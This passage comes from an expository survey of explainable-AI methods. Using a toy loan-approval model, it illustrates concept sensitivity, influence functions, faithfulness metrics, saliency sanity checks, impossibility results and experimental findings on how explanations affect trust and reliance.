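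Later methods are meant to make the results more useful. DiCE returns several different counterfactuals at once, so an applicant can choose one she can act on. Sovrano and colleagues rate it highly for naming only features that matter, but give it their lowest mark for stability, because its search starts from random points and may give a different answer each time. They still name the distance measure and the assumption of independent features as its main weaknesses. Zhong also describes hybrids that use SHAP scores to guide the search for a counterfactual. In the AND example, a poor baseline such as (0, 0) would make the scores useless as a guide, because the feature the refused applicant needs to change would have a score of 0.

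The law may give banks a reason to use such methods. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, and Sovrano and colleagues explain that the Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of a decision. A counterfactual identifies one of these elements, but the applicant would still need to know about any others.

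### Sensitivity to a concept

A score for each pixel does not reveal whether a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV to test such ideas. The analyst collects examples of the concept, such as 30 pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures. She runs the network on both sets and records the activations, which are the numbers inside one of its layers. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction that points from "random" to "striped" becomes the concept vector v. For each picture x, the sensitivity is

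S(x) = ∇h(activations of x) · v

where h is the part of the network between that layer and the output for "zebra". A positive S means that moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra output. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

The loan model has no inner layers, so suppose instead that a network reads account statements, computes a and b as activations in its last layer, and multiplies them. The analyst wants to test the concept "steady salary", and its concept vector is, say, (1, 0), which points only along the income activation a. The gradient of ab is (b, a), so the sensitivity S equals b. S is 1 for all 30 approved past applicants, so the TCAV score for approvals is 100%. For the refused applicant, S is 0, because no salary would help her while her payment record is bad.

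Now suppose that people with steady salaries in the analyst's examples also tended to pay on time, which would be unsurprising. The vector might then be (0.8, 0.6), and the refused applicant's sensitivity would be

0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

She would conclude that a steadier salary would improve her chances, when the whole effect comes from the payment record, which the vector also captures. TCAV assumes that the examples differ from the random ones only in the concept, which is seldom true of everyday examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, evidently because the vector included what executives wear.

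They did guard against meaningless concepts. Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if the analyst picked both at random, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test doesn't catch mixed concepts, since "steady salary" would be mixed with punctual payment in every run.

The score also counts only the sign of S, not its size. A concept that raises the output slightly for every zebra gets 100%, while one that raises it strongly for half of them and lowers it for the rest gets 50%. A score of 100% therefore does not measure how important a concept is. The method also relies on small changes to the network's internal representation of each picture, and a small step towards "striped" may not correspond to any picture that a camera could take.

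Zhong's 2026 framework requires a record of assumptions. For TCAV, this record would need to include the example pictures, because the method has no other definition of the concept.

### Training examples

Another way to explain an output is to find the past cases in the training data that affected it most. In principle, the bank could delete one past loan, retrain the model, and check how the new applicant's estimate changes. With several hundred thousand loans this would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining:

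influence of past case z on new case t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a case, and ∇L is how that error changes as the parameters change. H is the curvature of the average training error, which reflects how much the other cases limit changes in the parameters. The result is the rate at which the error on t changes as training gives more weight to z. Like a gradient, it is a local estimate, here for slight changes to the training set.

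A small example shows how to interpret such estimates. Suppose that the bank's model learned to refuse high-income applicants with late payments from the 20 such people in its records, 18 of whom defaulted. If the model simply averages their outcomes, its estimated risk of default for the refused applicant is 0.90. The influence method estimates the effect of deleting one loan, and here the analyst can check it by recalculating the average:

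| Deleted loan | Estimated change in risk | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 18 that defaulted | −0.005 | −0.0053 |
| One of the 2 that were repaid | +0.045 | +0.0474 |

The estimates are close. They also show that the two borrowers who repaid are the most influential past cases, because they differ most from the model's prediction. Koh and Liang found the same tendency in logistic regression, where cases with a high training error have more influence. A user therefore needs to know the sign of each score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines a score as positive if deleting the case would reduce the model's confidence in its prediction, and negative if deleting it would increase that confidence. Without the sign, the loan officer might present a borrower who repaid as the main reason for a refusal.

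Each defaulter has an influence of only 0.005, which could also mislead a user into concluding that past defaults hardly affected the refusal. Adding up the estimates for all 18 predicts that deleting them would lower the risk by 0.09, to 0.81. If the bank deleted all 18, only the two repaid loans would remain and the estimated risk would drop to 0. The sum is so far off because the cases are similar enough to substitute for one another, much as the payment record and the postcode could in the Shapley example.

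A list of the most similar past cases is simpler to produce than a list of the most influential ones, but it compares only the inputs. Influence also depends on what the model learned from each case. On handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found a training picture of a 7 that made their model less likely to recognise another 7 correctly, an effect that a search for similar pictures would not have revealed.

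The formula assumes that the error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither usually holds for a deep network. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched actual retraining for a logistic regression on the digits, and they report that the method still gave useful information for networks that break the assumptions. An analyst could check a few of the highest influence estimates for the bank's neural network by deleting those loans and retraining, which is practical for a handful of loans.

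## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful to its model

An influence estimate predicts a specific number, so an analyst can check it by deleting a loan from the training data and retraining the model. A list of feature scores is harder to check because someone must first decide what the scores imply about the model, and researchers have done this in many ways. According to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), the software toolkit Quantus alone offers over 30 metrics for explanations, and two metrics can give opposite results for the same explanation.

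### Comparing a surrogate with its model

Surrogates are the easiest explanations to test because they have outputs of their own. The equally weighted surrogate for the AND model, g(a, b) = −1/4 + a/2 + b/2, matched all four of the model's decisions, so its fidelity by the share of equal labels was 100%. A stricter measure compares the numbers themselves:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − f̄)²

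where f̄ is the model's average output. R² is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output, 0 if it does no better than always returning the average, and negative if it does worse. The surrogate is off by 1/4 for each applicant, so its squared errors add up to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. The model's outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their squared distances from the average of 1/4 add up to 3/4. R² is therefore 1 − (1/4)/(3/4) = 2/3.

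The table also includes scores for a/2 + b/2, the surrogate KernelSHAP produced for the approved applicant. The last row weights each error by how many of the 100 past applicants from the earlier example it applies to. Only 30 of them met exactly one of the two conditions.

| Measure of fidelity | −1/4 + a/2 + b/2 | a/2 + b/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal labels, approving outputs above 1/2 | 100% | 100% |
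| Equal labels, approving outputs of 1/2 or more | 100% | 50% |
| R², each kind of applicant counted once | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| R², weighted by 100 past applicants | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The second surrogate does much better in the last row because the applicants it gets wrong are less common in the real population. A surrogate's fidelity score depends on the choice of measure, cut-off and inputs.

LIME's R² of 2/3 on the AND model is the highest that any sum of separate contributions can reach on these four applicants, because the remaining third of the variance comes from the way the two features combine. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use this limit to distinguish a poor explanation from a model that no additive explanation could describe well. They turn each explanation into a predictor and measure its R² against the black box on new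 data. For SHAP, they average the scores that a feature receives at similar values, which gives one curve per feature, and then add up the curves. They also add up partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output as one feature varies. They prove that if the features are independent, the sum of these plots is the best additive summary of a model. For the AND model with all four applicants equally common, this sum is the surrogate with an R² of 2/3.

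On 13 real datasets, SHAP reached an average R² of 0.80, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. LIME's average rose to 0.76 when Selbæk and Hammer rescaled its curves to fit the model, so its scores contained much of the right information but on the wrong scale. But on synthetic data with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence in all five designs. A bank would therefore need to know how strongly its features are correlated before applying the overall ranking to its own model.

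Selbæk and Hammer also use their results to question Rudin's case for interpretable models. Given one case with a yes outcome and one with a no, their black boxes ranked the two in the right order 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an additive model trained directly on the outcomes and 89.5% for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP. They conclude that a user could keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what an interpretable model would show. But these figures are averages, and an additive explanation will give misleading reasons to an applicant whom the bank refuses because of a combination of features, even if it works well for most other people.

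### Removing and restoring features

Many explanations only rank features by importance. Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, introduced two tests for such rankings. Deletion removes features from the input, starting with the one ranked highest, and insertion adds them to a baseline in the same order:

deletion = average of f(x without its top k features), for k = 0, 1, …, d

insertion = average of f(baseline with the top k features of x), for k = 0, 1, …, d

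A good ranking makes the output fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion. Suppose the AND model also receives a postcode, which it ignores. For the approved applicant, with 0 as the value of a removed feature, three possible rankings score as follows:

| Ranking of the features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Income, payment record, postcode | 0.25 | 0.50 |
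| Income, postcode, payment record | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Postcode, income, payment record | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both tests show that the ranking with the postcode first is unfaithful, but they give opposite results for the ranking with the postcode second. Deletion gives that ranking the best possible score, because removing her income, which is ranked first, is enough to lose her the loan. Insertion gives it the worst possible score, because she doesn't get the loan until her payment record, which is ranked last, is added.

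DeYoung and colleagues proposed a similar pair of tests for explanations that only name the features, or the words of a text, behind an output:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the named features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the named features alone)

High comprehensiveness is good. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the named features should support the output by themselves. Suppose the bank tells the approved applicant that she got the loan because of her high income. Comprehensiveness is 1 − f(0, 1) = 1, the best possible score, and sufficiency is 1 − f(1, 0) = 1, the worst. The scores differ in quality because she needed her high income to get the loan, but it wasn't enough by itself. If the bank instead lent to anyone with either a high income or a clean record, both scores would be 0, which is the worst score for comprehensiveness and the best for sufficiency.

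Infidelity, a metric from Yeh and colleagues, tests the size of the scores as well as their order:

infidelity = average over changes I of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of feature scores, I is the amount subtracted from each feature, and φ · I is the fall in output that the scores predict. Lower is better. For the approved applicant, the result depends on which features the analyst removes together:

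| Features removed in the test | Scores ½ and ½ | Scores ⅔ and ⅔ | Scores 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone or record alone, equally often | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Both together | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |
| All three removals, equally often | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Each set of scores does best in one row, and Shapley's ½ and ½ do so when the analyst removes both features. Sarpong and Commey note that Yeh and colleagues derived the scores that minimise infidelity for any distribution of changes. In the last row, those scores are ⅔ and ⅔. The analyst's choice of changes therefore largely determines which scores do best.

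Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of the metrics infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. For each pair of metrics, there is a model, an input and two explanations that the metrics rank in opposite orders.

### Altered inputs and retraining

All of these tests run the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. If an analyst covers part of a photograph with a grey square and the output for "dog" falls, the hidden part may have mattered, or the classifier may have reacted to the square, which no training photograph contained.

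*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explanation methods by deletion and insertion also depends heavily on what replaces the removed features, such as noise or a plausible reconstruction of the missing area. In the loan example, if the analyst "removed" the approved applicant's features by setting them to 1, nothing would change and every explanation would get the same score.

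Hooker and colleagues responded with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Throughout the dataset, it masks the features that an explanation ranks highest, then trains a new model on the masked data and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on randomly masked data. If the explanation is good, accuracy should fall much more than it does with random masking. Because the new model has seen masked inputs in training, their unfamiliarity can no longer account for the loss. A companion test, KAR, keeps only the highest-ranked features and checks whether a new model can still learn from them. Sarpong and Commey consider this approach among the more defensible, but every measurement requires training a new model, so researchers have used it only on a small scale.

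Retraining creates a different problem because it tests a new model instead of the one being explained. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an applicant's postcode reveals whether she has paid late, and that a correct explanation shows the bank's model using the payment record and ignoring the postcode. ROAR deletes the payment record and retrains, but the new model gets the same information from the postcode, so its accuracy does not fall. The correct explanation therefore looks no better than a random one. Deletion without retraining would have given the right answer here, because it tests the bank's own model.

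### Planted answers and human predictions

Another way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model whose reasons are already known. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol from Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The researchers add a word to the training texts that gives away the correct label, check that the trained classifier relies on it, and then see whether each method ranks that word near the top. A simple score is

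recovery = (number of texts in which the planted word is among the top k) / (number of texts tested)

*XAI-Units* (2025), which benchmarks explanation methods with small tests like programmers' unit tests, argues that metrics without ground truth usually give only a rough comparison of methods. Ground truth can also expose bad metrics. Selbæk and Hammer cite research in which several popular fidelity metrics failed to recover the correct scores even on transparent models.

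A planted test is strongest when the question has a definite answer. The AND model ignores postcode, so a method is wrong if it gives postcode a positive score for contributing to the decision. But knowing the whole formula does not settle whether income should score ½ or 1. A method that finds a planted word may also miss a subtler pattern that a model has learned from real data, such as a combination of debts and district.

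Planted shortcuts are better evidence of fidelity than labels that people draw on the input. In the pointing game, for example, a heat map passes if its brightest pixel lies inside the box a person drew around the object. A faithful heat map for the wolf classifier that relied on snow would fail this test, while a map that falsely highlighted the animal would pass. The pointing game therefore measures plausibility at least as much as fidelity.

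Simulatability is a test with people. Participants try to predict the model's output for new cases, some with explanations and some without:

gain = (share predicted correctly with explanations) − (share predicted correctly without them)

If loan officers correctly predict 70 out of 100 of a model's decisions without explanations and 85 with them, the gain is 15 percentage points. They must predict what the model will decide even when they think it is wrong, so the experiment doesn't test whether they make better loans. The explanations also must not reveal the decision, because an officer who reads "her late payment led to the refusal" can predict a refusal without understanding the model.

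Pruthi and colleagues replaced human participants with a second model and measured how much it improved when it was trained with explanations. Selbæk and Hammer object that a powerful second model may find patterns that the explanations never conveyed, so their own predictor only adds up curves. Their test is cheaper and more repeatable than one with people, but it cannot detect an explanation that nobody understands. They acknowledge that a method that spreads its information across forty features could score well and still be useless to a practitioner.

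### Do the metrics rank methods alike?

Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to fidelity metrics for images and found that the metrics did not measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey report that a method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. *Position* (2026) reports similar results from LATEC, a 2024 benchmark that combined 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics, where conflicts between the metrics made the rankings unreliable.

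More recent benchmarks have found groups of metrics that agree. *DocXEval* (2026) tested explanations of models that interpret documents and found that five fidelity metrics, including sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, gave strongly correlated rankings of the methods. Faithfulness correlation measures whether, when random sets of features are removed, the output falls most for the sets with the highest total scores. Two other metrics, apparently infidelity and monotonicity, correlated with none of the rest and did not reliably separate the methods.

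Five metrics could agree because they share the same mistake. To test them against a known answer, Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding increasing amounts of noise to each feature's curve, or by shuffling its values so that, for example, the effect of a high income became attached to a low one. A metric passed if it gave the intact explanation the better score, which would happen half the time by chance.

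| Metric | Moderate noise | Shuffled values | Average over four kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| R² of the rebuilt predictor | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity (change in scores after a small change in input) | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness (few features hold most of the score) | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity (how widely the scores are spread) | 34% | 28% | 32% |

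Infidelity usually gave the shuffled explanation a better score than the real one. The last two metrics always gave damaged explanations better scores, though neither is meant to measure fidelity. Noise tends to inflate some feature's score by chance, which makes the explanation look simpler. A bank that chose explanations for their simplicity could therefore end up with worse ones.

Selbæk and Hammer point out that the test somewhat favours the R² metric, because it damages the same curves from which they rebuild their predictor. The test is also much easier than choosing between two working methods. The two best metrics in the table ranked four intact explanation methods on the same model and data, and the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.45, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. Both metrics can detect a ruined explanation, but they often differ on whether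 SHAP or partial dependence scores higher.

Surveys of quality criteria have not settled which metric to use. Löfström and colleagues reviewed 15 surveys and found eleven measurable criteria, with fidelity among the four most widely accepted. Their table lists seven sources for fidelity and twelve for appropriate trust. They found no threshold for either, so a researcher could say that one explanation is more faithful than another but not that it is faithful enough. Nauta and colleagues later organised the criteria into a set of properties called Co-12, and fidelity covers only part of that set. Sovrano and colleagues divide faithfulness into three properties, which require an explanation to include only features that affect the output, omit only features that don't, and cover the model's full rationale. They found no metrics that could score every kind of method on these properties.

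### Explanations that ignored the model

Before comparing explanations, it helps to check that they depend on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods failed this test. They replaced the learned parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A saliency map that explains what a classifier learned should change as those parameters are lost.

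The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was wrecked. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map for a wrecked network as for a trained one, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps looked sensible because they traced the outlines of objects. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, made very similar pictures without using a classifier.

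In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues argue that an explanation that stayed the same when diagnoses were randomly assigned to CT scans would not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

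Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. When the researchers randomised the top layers, the correlation between the old and new scores dropped to about zero, as it should. But when they ignored the scores' signs, the maps remained similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the original photograph. The method multiplies gradients by the pixels' differences from the baseline, so the photograph can remain visible even if the gradients are meaningless. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as passing both checks, which is true of the signed scores but overstates how well the maps that users see perform.

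Later work confirmed part of this result and disputed the rest. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, was sensitive to randomised parameters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the images. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients passed. On a photograph of a single bird, a trained and an untrained network may both produce a map of the bird because there is little else to highlight. The original failure is still a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks convincing, but it doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation is useless for every task. Passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful either, since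 a map can change with the model and still misrepresent it.

A similar dispute concerned attention weights. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that these often fail as explanations, because an analyst can replace a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same output. For example, suppose a model gives two words attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the internal value of each word is 2. The output is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, and swapping the weights also gives 2. A user who read the weights as importance would wrongly conclude that the first word mattered nine times as much as the second.

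Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the swapped weights were not a real alternative, because a model has to compute its weights for every text from one set of parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Serrano and Smith set some of the weights to zero and found that high weights were only a noisy guide to what mattered for the output. These experiments give little reason to assume that a word with a high weight had a large effect. In 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still included attention weights among the methods that researchers use to score words.

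### Disagreement and impossibility

Explanation methods often contradict one another, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey compared six attribution methods on four tasks and report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5. *Position* reports that 84% of the practitioners studied encountered conflicting explanations of the same output and had no standard way to resolve the conflict. A loan officer faced with such a conflict might keep the explanation that sounds most plausible, which may not be the most faithful.

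Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as the refused applicant's different scores from two baselines showed. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if both methods share choices such as the baseline and the altered inputs. Differences in these choices explain much of the conflict, but knowing this does not help an officer who sees two bar charts with no mention of a baseline.

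Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a single method, even when used consistently, may not answer a user's question. Their main theorem covers complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes a "mildly rich" class of possible models, which is flexible enough for two models to match at a few points and differ elsewhere.

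Under these conditions, nobody can guarantee that someone using the scores will predict the model's response to a changed input better than by random guessing. Suppose, for example, that two banks' models use income as their only feature, and both approve loans with probability 0.2 at zero income and 0.5 at €42,000. Completeness requires income to have a score of 0.3 in both models. But at €45,000 the first model might return 0.6 and the second 0.4, so an applicant earning €42,000 cannot tell from the score whether a pay rise would help.

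Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to advising people how to change a decision and to detecting features a model should not rely on. They also show that errors remain fairly likely for some very simple models outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem does not imply that feature scores are always useless, since strong additional assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm could restore the guarantee. The bank can also still run its model at €45,000 and look at the result.

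*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) when features are strongly correlated. Suppose the payment record and the district carry the same information, and the bank trains two equally accurate models, one relying on the record and the other on the district. A faithful ranking has to change between the models, so it isn't stable. Keeping the same ranking makes it unfaithful to one of them, and tying the two features makes it incomplete. This matters to a bank that retrains its model every month and wants to give consistent reasons, but it doesn't prevent a faithful ranking for any single model.

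These results may not hold if developers are trying to deceive the user, because they can build a model whose post-hoc explanations look harmless. LIME and KernelSHAP test a model on artificial inputs, and a model can behave differently on those than on real applicants. Researchers have also changed heat maps almost at will with hardly any effect on the outputs. A deletion test might not expose a deceptive model, because it also uses artificial inputs and may support the false explanation. An auditor is more likely to detect the deception by examining the model's internals or by comparing its decisions on real applicants who differ mainly in their district.

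### Choosing a test for the claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the fidelity requirement is incomplete, whereas much of this criticism treats fidelity as a single property that the metrics fail to measure. An explanation must make a definite claim before its accuracy can be judged, and a list of features does not. The list might mean that the features were necessary for the decision or that they were sufficient for it. A method may therefore identify one kind of feature well and the other badly, and the right test depends on how people will use the explanation.

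They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing these reasons. The method groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, calculates Shapley values for the difference, and names the factors with the largest contributions. If it were applied to the AND model, an applicant with a low income and a late payment would receive equal scores for both, so a notice with room for one reason could name either.

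Suppose the notice names her income. The notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination by making lenders disclose what they considered, and the model did consider income. They are also meant to help applicants improve, but this notice fails to do that because the bank would refuse her again even if she doubled her income. The official interpretation of the rules also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. This favours naming both factors and testing whether changing them together would reverse the decision.

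The rules leave other choices open, including the baseline for comparison. The same interpretation gives two example methods for finding the reasons, one that compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score and another that compares her with all applicants. Either method is allowed, though they can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

This defence accounts well for the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, where both results are useful. It does not justify a metric that scores a shuffled explanation above an intact one, or a heat map that is meant to show what a network has learned but stays the same when the network's parameters are random. A bank could also easily abuse the defence by running ten tests and claiming that the one it passed was the relevant one. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) found in eleven surveys that researchers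 often present metrics without saying what property they measure, and seldom acknowledge conflicts between them. It proposes a standard card on which researchers would report the property, the conditions under which the metric is valid and any disagreement with other metrics. A bank that had to complete the first two entries before testing its explanations would find it harder to choose a favourable metric afterwards.

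## How explanations affect trust and reliance

Most experiments on explanations put people in the loan officer's position, where they must decide whether to follow a recommendation without knowing how faithful its explanation is. Researchers show one group an AI system's recommendations alone and another group the same recommendations with explanations. They then compare how much participants in each group trust the system, how often they follow its advice and how many of their decisions are right.

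### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate job applicants with an algorithm's help and, after each rating, score their trust in the algorithm on a five-point scale. Such answers are easy to collect but imprecise. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI system's skin cancer predictions on separate sliders for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. The correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Researchers define these terms differently, but participants seem to have given the same overall judgment on each slider.

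Reliance is behaviour, and the simplest measure of it is the share of final decisions that agree with the advice. This overstates the influence of the advice. Suppose an officer would have agreed with 80 of 100 recommendations anyway and adopts five of the other 20. Her agreement rate is 85%, although the advice changed only five decisions. To isolate those, experimenters can record a first choice, reveal the recommendation, and then record a final choice:

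switch rate = (recommendations adopted after an initial disagreement) / (initial disagreements)

Here it is 5/20, or 25%. When the answer is a number, such as an applicant's suitability from 0 to 100, researchers can instead measure how far the person's final rating is from the system's.

These measures count following bad advice the same as following good advice. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and that an officer accepts 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The bank adds a persuasive explanation, and her acceptance rises to 90% for both. The last column shows the results for a different explanation that helps her tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

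| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Overall acceptance | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Acceptance of right minus wrong advice | 0 points | 0 points | 50 points |
| Correct final decisions | 62 | 74 | 84 |

The officer relies on the model more when given the persuasive explanation, but is no better at telling its good advice from its bad advice. That explanation would still rank first in an experiment that measured only agreement with the model.

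Her correct decisions still rise from 62 to 74, because the model is right more often than she is and rejecting a wrong yes-or-no recommendation gives the right decision. If the model were right on only 40 of the 100 applications, the same rise in acceptance would reduce her correct decisions from 46 to 42. Better decisions are therefore weak evidence that people understood an explanation, since they may just have deferred to a good model. Accepting every recommendation would give the officer 80 correct decisions. To do better, she has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones, as she does in the last column.

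Reported trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) found that people given made-up explanations reported more trust in an AI system but followed its suggestions less, though only 31 participants completed the trust questionnaire.

### The correlation between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability therefore accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.04).

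The narrow interval shows that the average is precise, but results differed widely between studies. I², the share of this variation that chance does not explain, was 78%. The between-study variance that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation could range from about zero to almost 0.4, depending on the setting.

The paper has several inconsistencies. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract but weak in the results section, and "weak" fits the scale they use. They also report the main result a second time as 0.194, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.210 and a much smaller test statistic, though the two estimates are close enough that the difference hardly matters. A more serious problem is the uncertainty about what some of the 90 included studies measured. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they say that 30 of the 90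 measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and they do not explain how they obtained correlations from these.

Even without these faults, the correlation would not measure the effect of fidelity on trust. Atf and Lewis group studies of SHAP, LIME, heat maps and interpretable models together as explainability, and their analysis has no variable for whether an explanation accurately described its model. If the bank told its officers that the model refused applicants because of their debts when it actually used their postcodes, and the officers trusted the model more as a result, this would strengthen the correlation.

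Questionnaires can also show a strong correlation between perceived explainability and trust when the explanations themselves have little effect. In *Explanation matters*, Hamm, Klesel and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment in which people tried to detect forged signatures. Adding SHAP explanations had only a small effect on how explainable participants found the system, but participants who found it more explainable trusted it considerably more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an explanation raises perceived explainability by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived explainability raises trust by 0.6 standard deviations. The explanation then raises trust by only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 standard deviations, although a survey would find a strong relationship between the two ratings. Hamm and colleagues also found that perceived explainability was related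 to hedonic factors (how enjoyable a system is to use), so a high rating may partly reflect a pleasant interface.

### Effects on the quality of decisions

Several meta-analyses test whether people make better decisions with explanations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pools nine articles and counts each experimental condition as a study. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments on people working with AI, with or without explanations. The newest, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 27 articles.

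The effects are in standard deviations. If participants' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.59 means 5.9 more correct decisions in 100, and an effect of 0.07 means 0.7 more.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect on performance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI advice with explanations against no help | +0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
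| Schemmer and colleagues | AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | +0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Haag | AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | Small gain |

The first row shows the combined effect of advice and explanations, and the second row suggests that the advice accounted for nearly all of the improvement. That estimate comes from only 11 conditions with 999 observations. Schemmer and colleagues calculate that the true effect in another experiment could plausibly range from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations may help or harm considerably in particular settings. The most harmful condition in their sample comes from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*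 (2020), in which Alufaisan and colleagues gave participants AI predictions with or without simple decision rules as explanations. One task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The predictions tended to help participants, but the rules did not improve their decisions further.

Haag's comparison of advice with and without explanations is much stronger evidence because it has 7,706 participants. It found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, so even the small average gain may be an overestimate. The type of explanation (feature scores, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference by itself.

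Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together. This result is less direct, because they compared experiments that provided explanations with others that did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. They suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the kind of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

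Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an AI that was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People working alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help, they scored 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation will be of limited use to a loan officer who cannot tell a good loan from a bad one herself.

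### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

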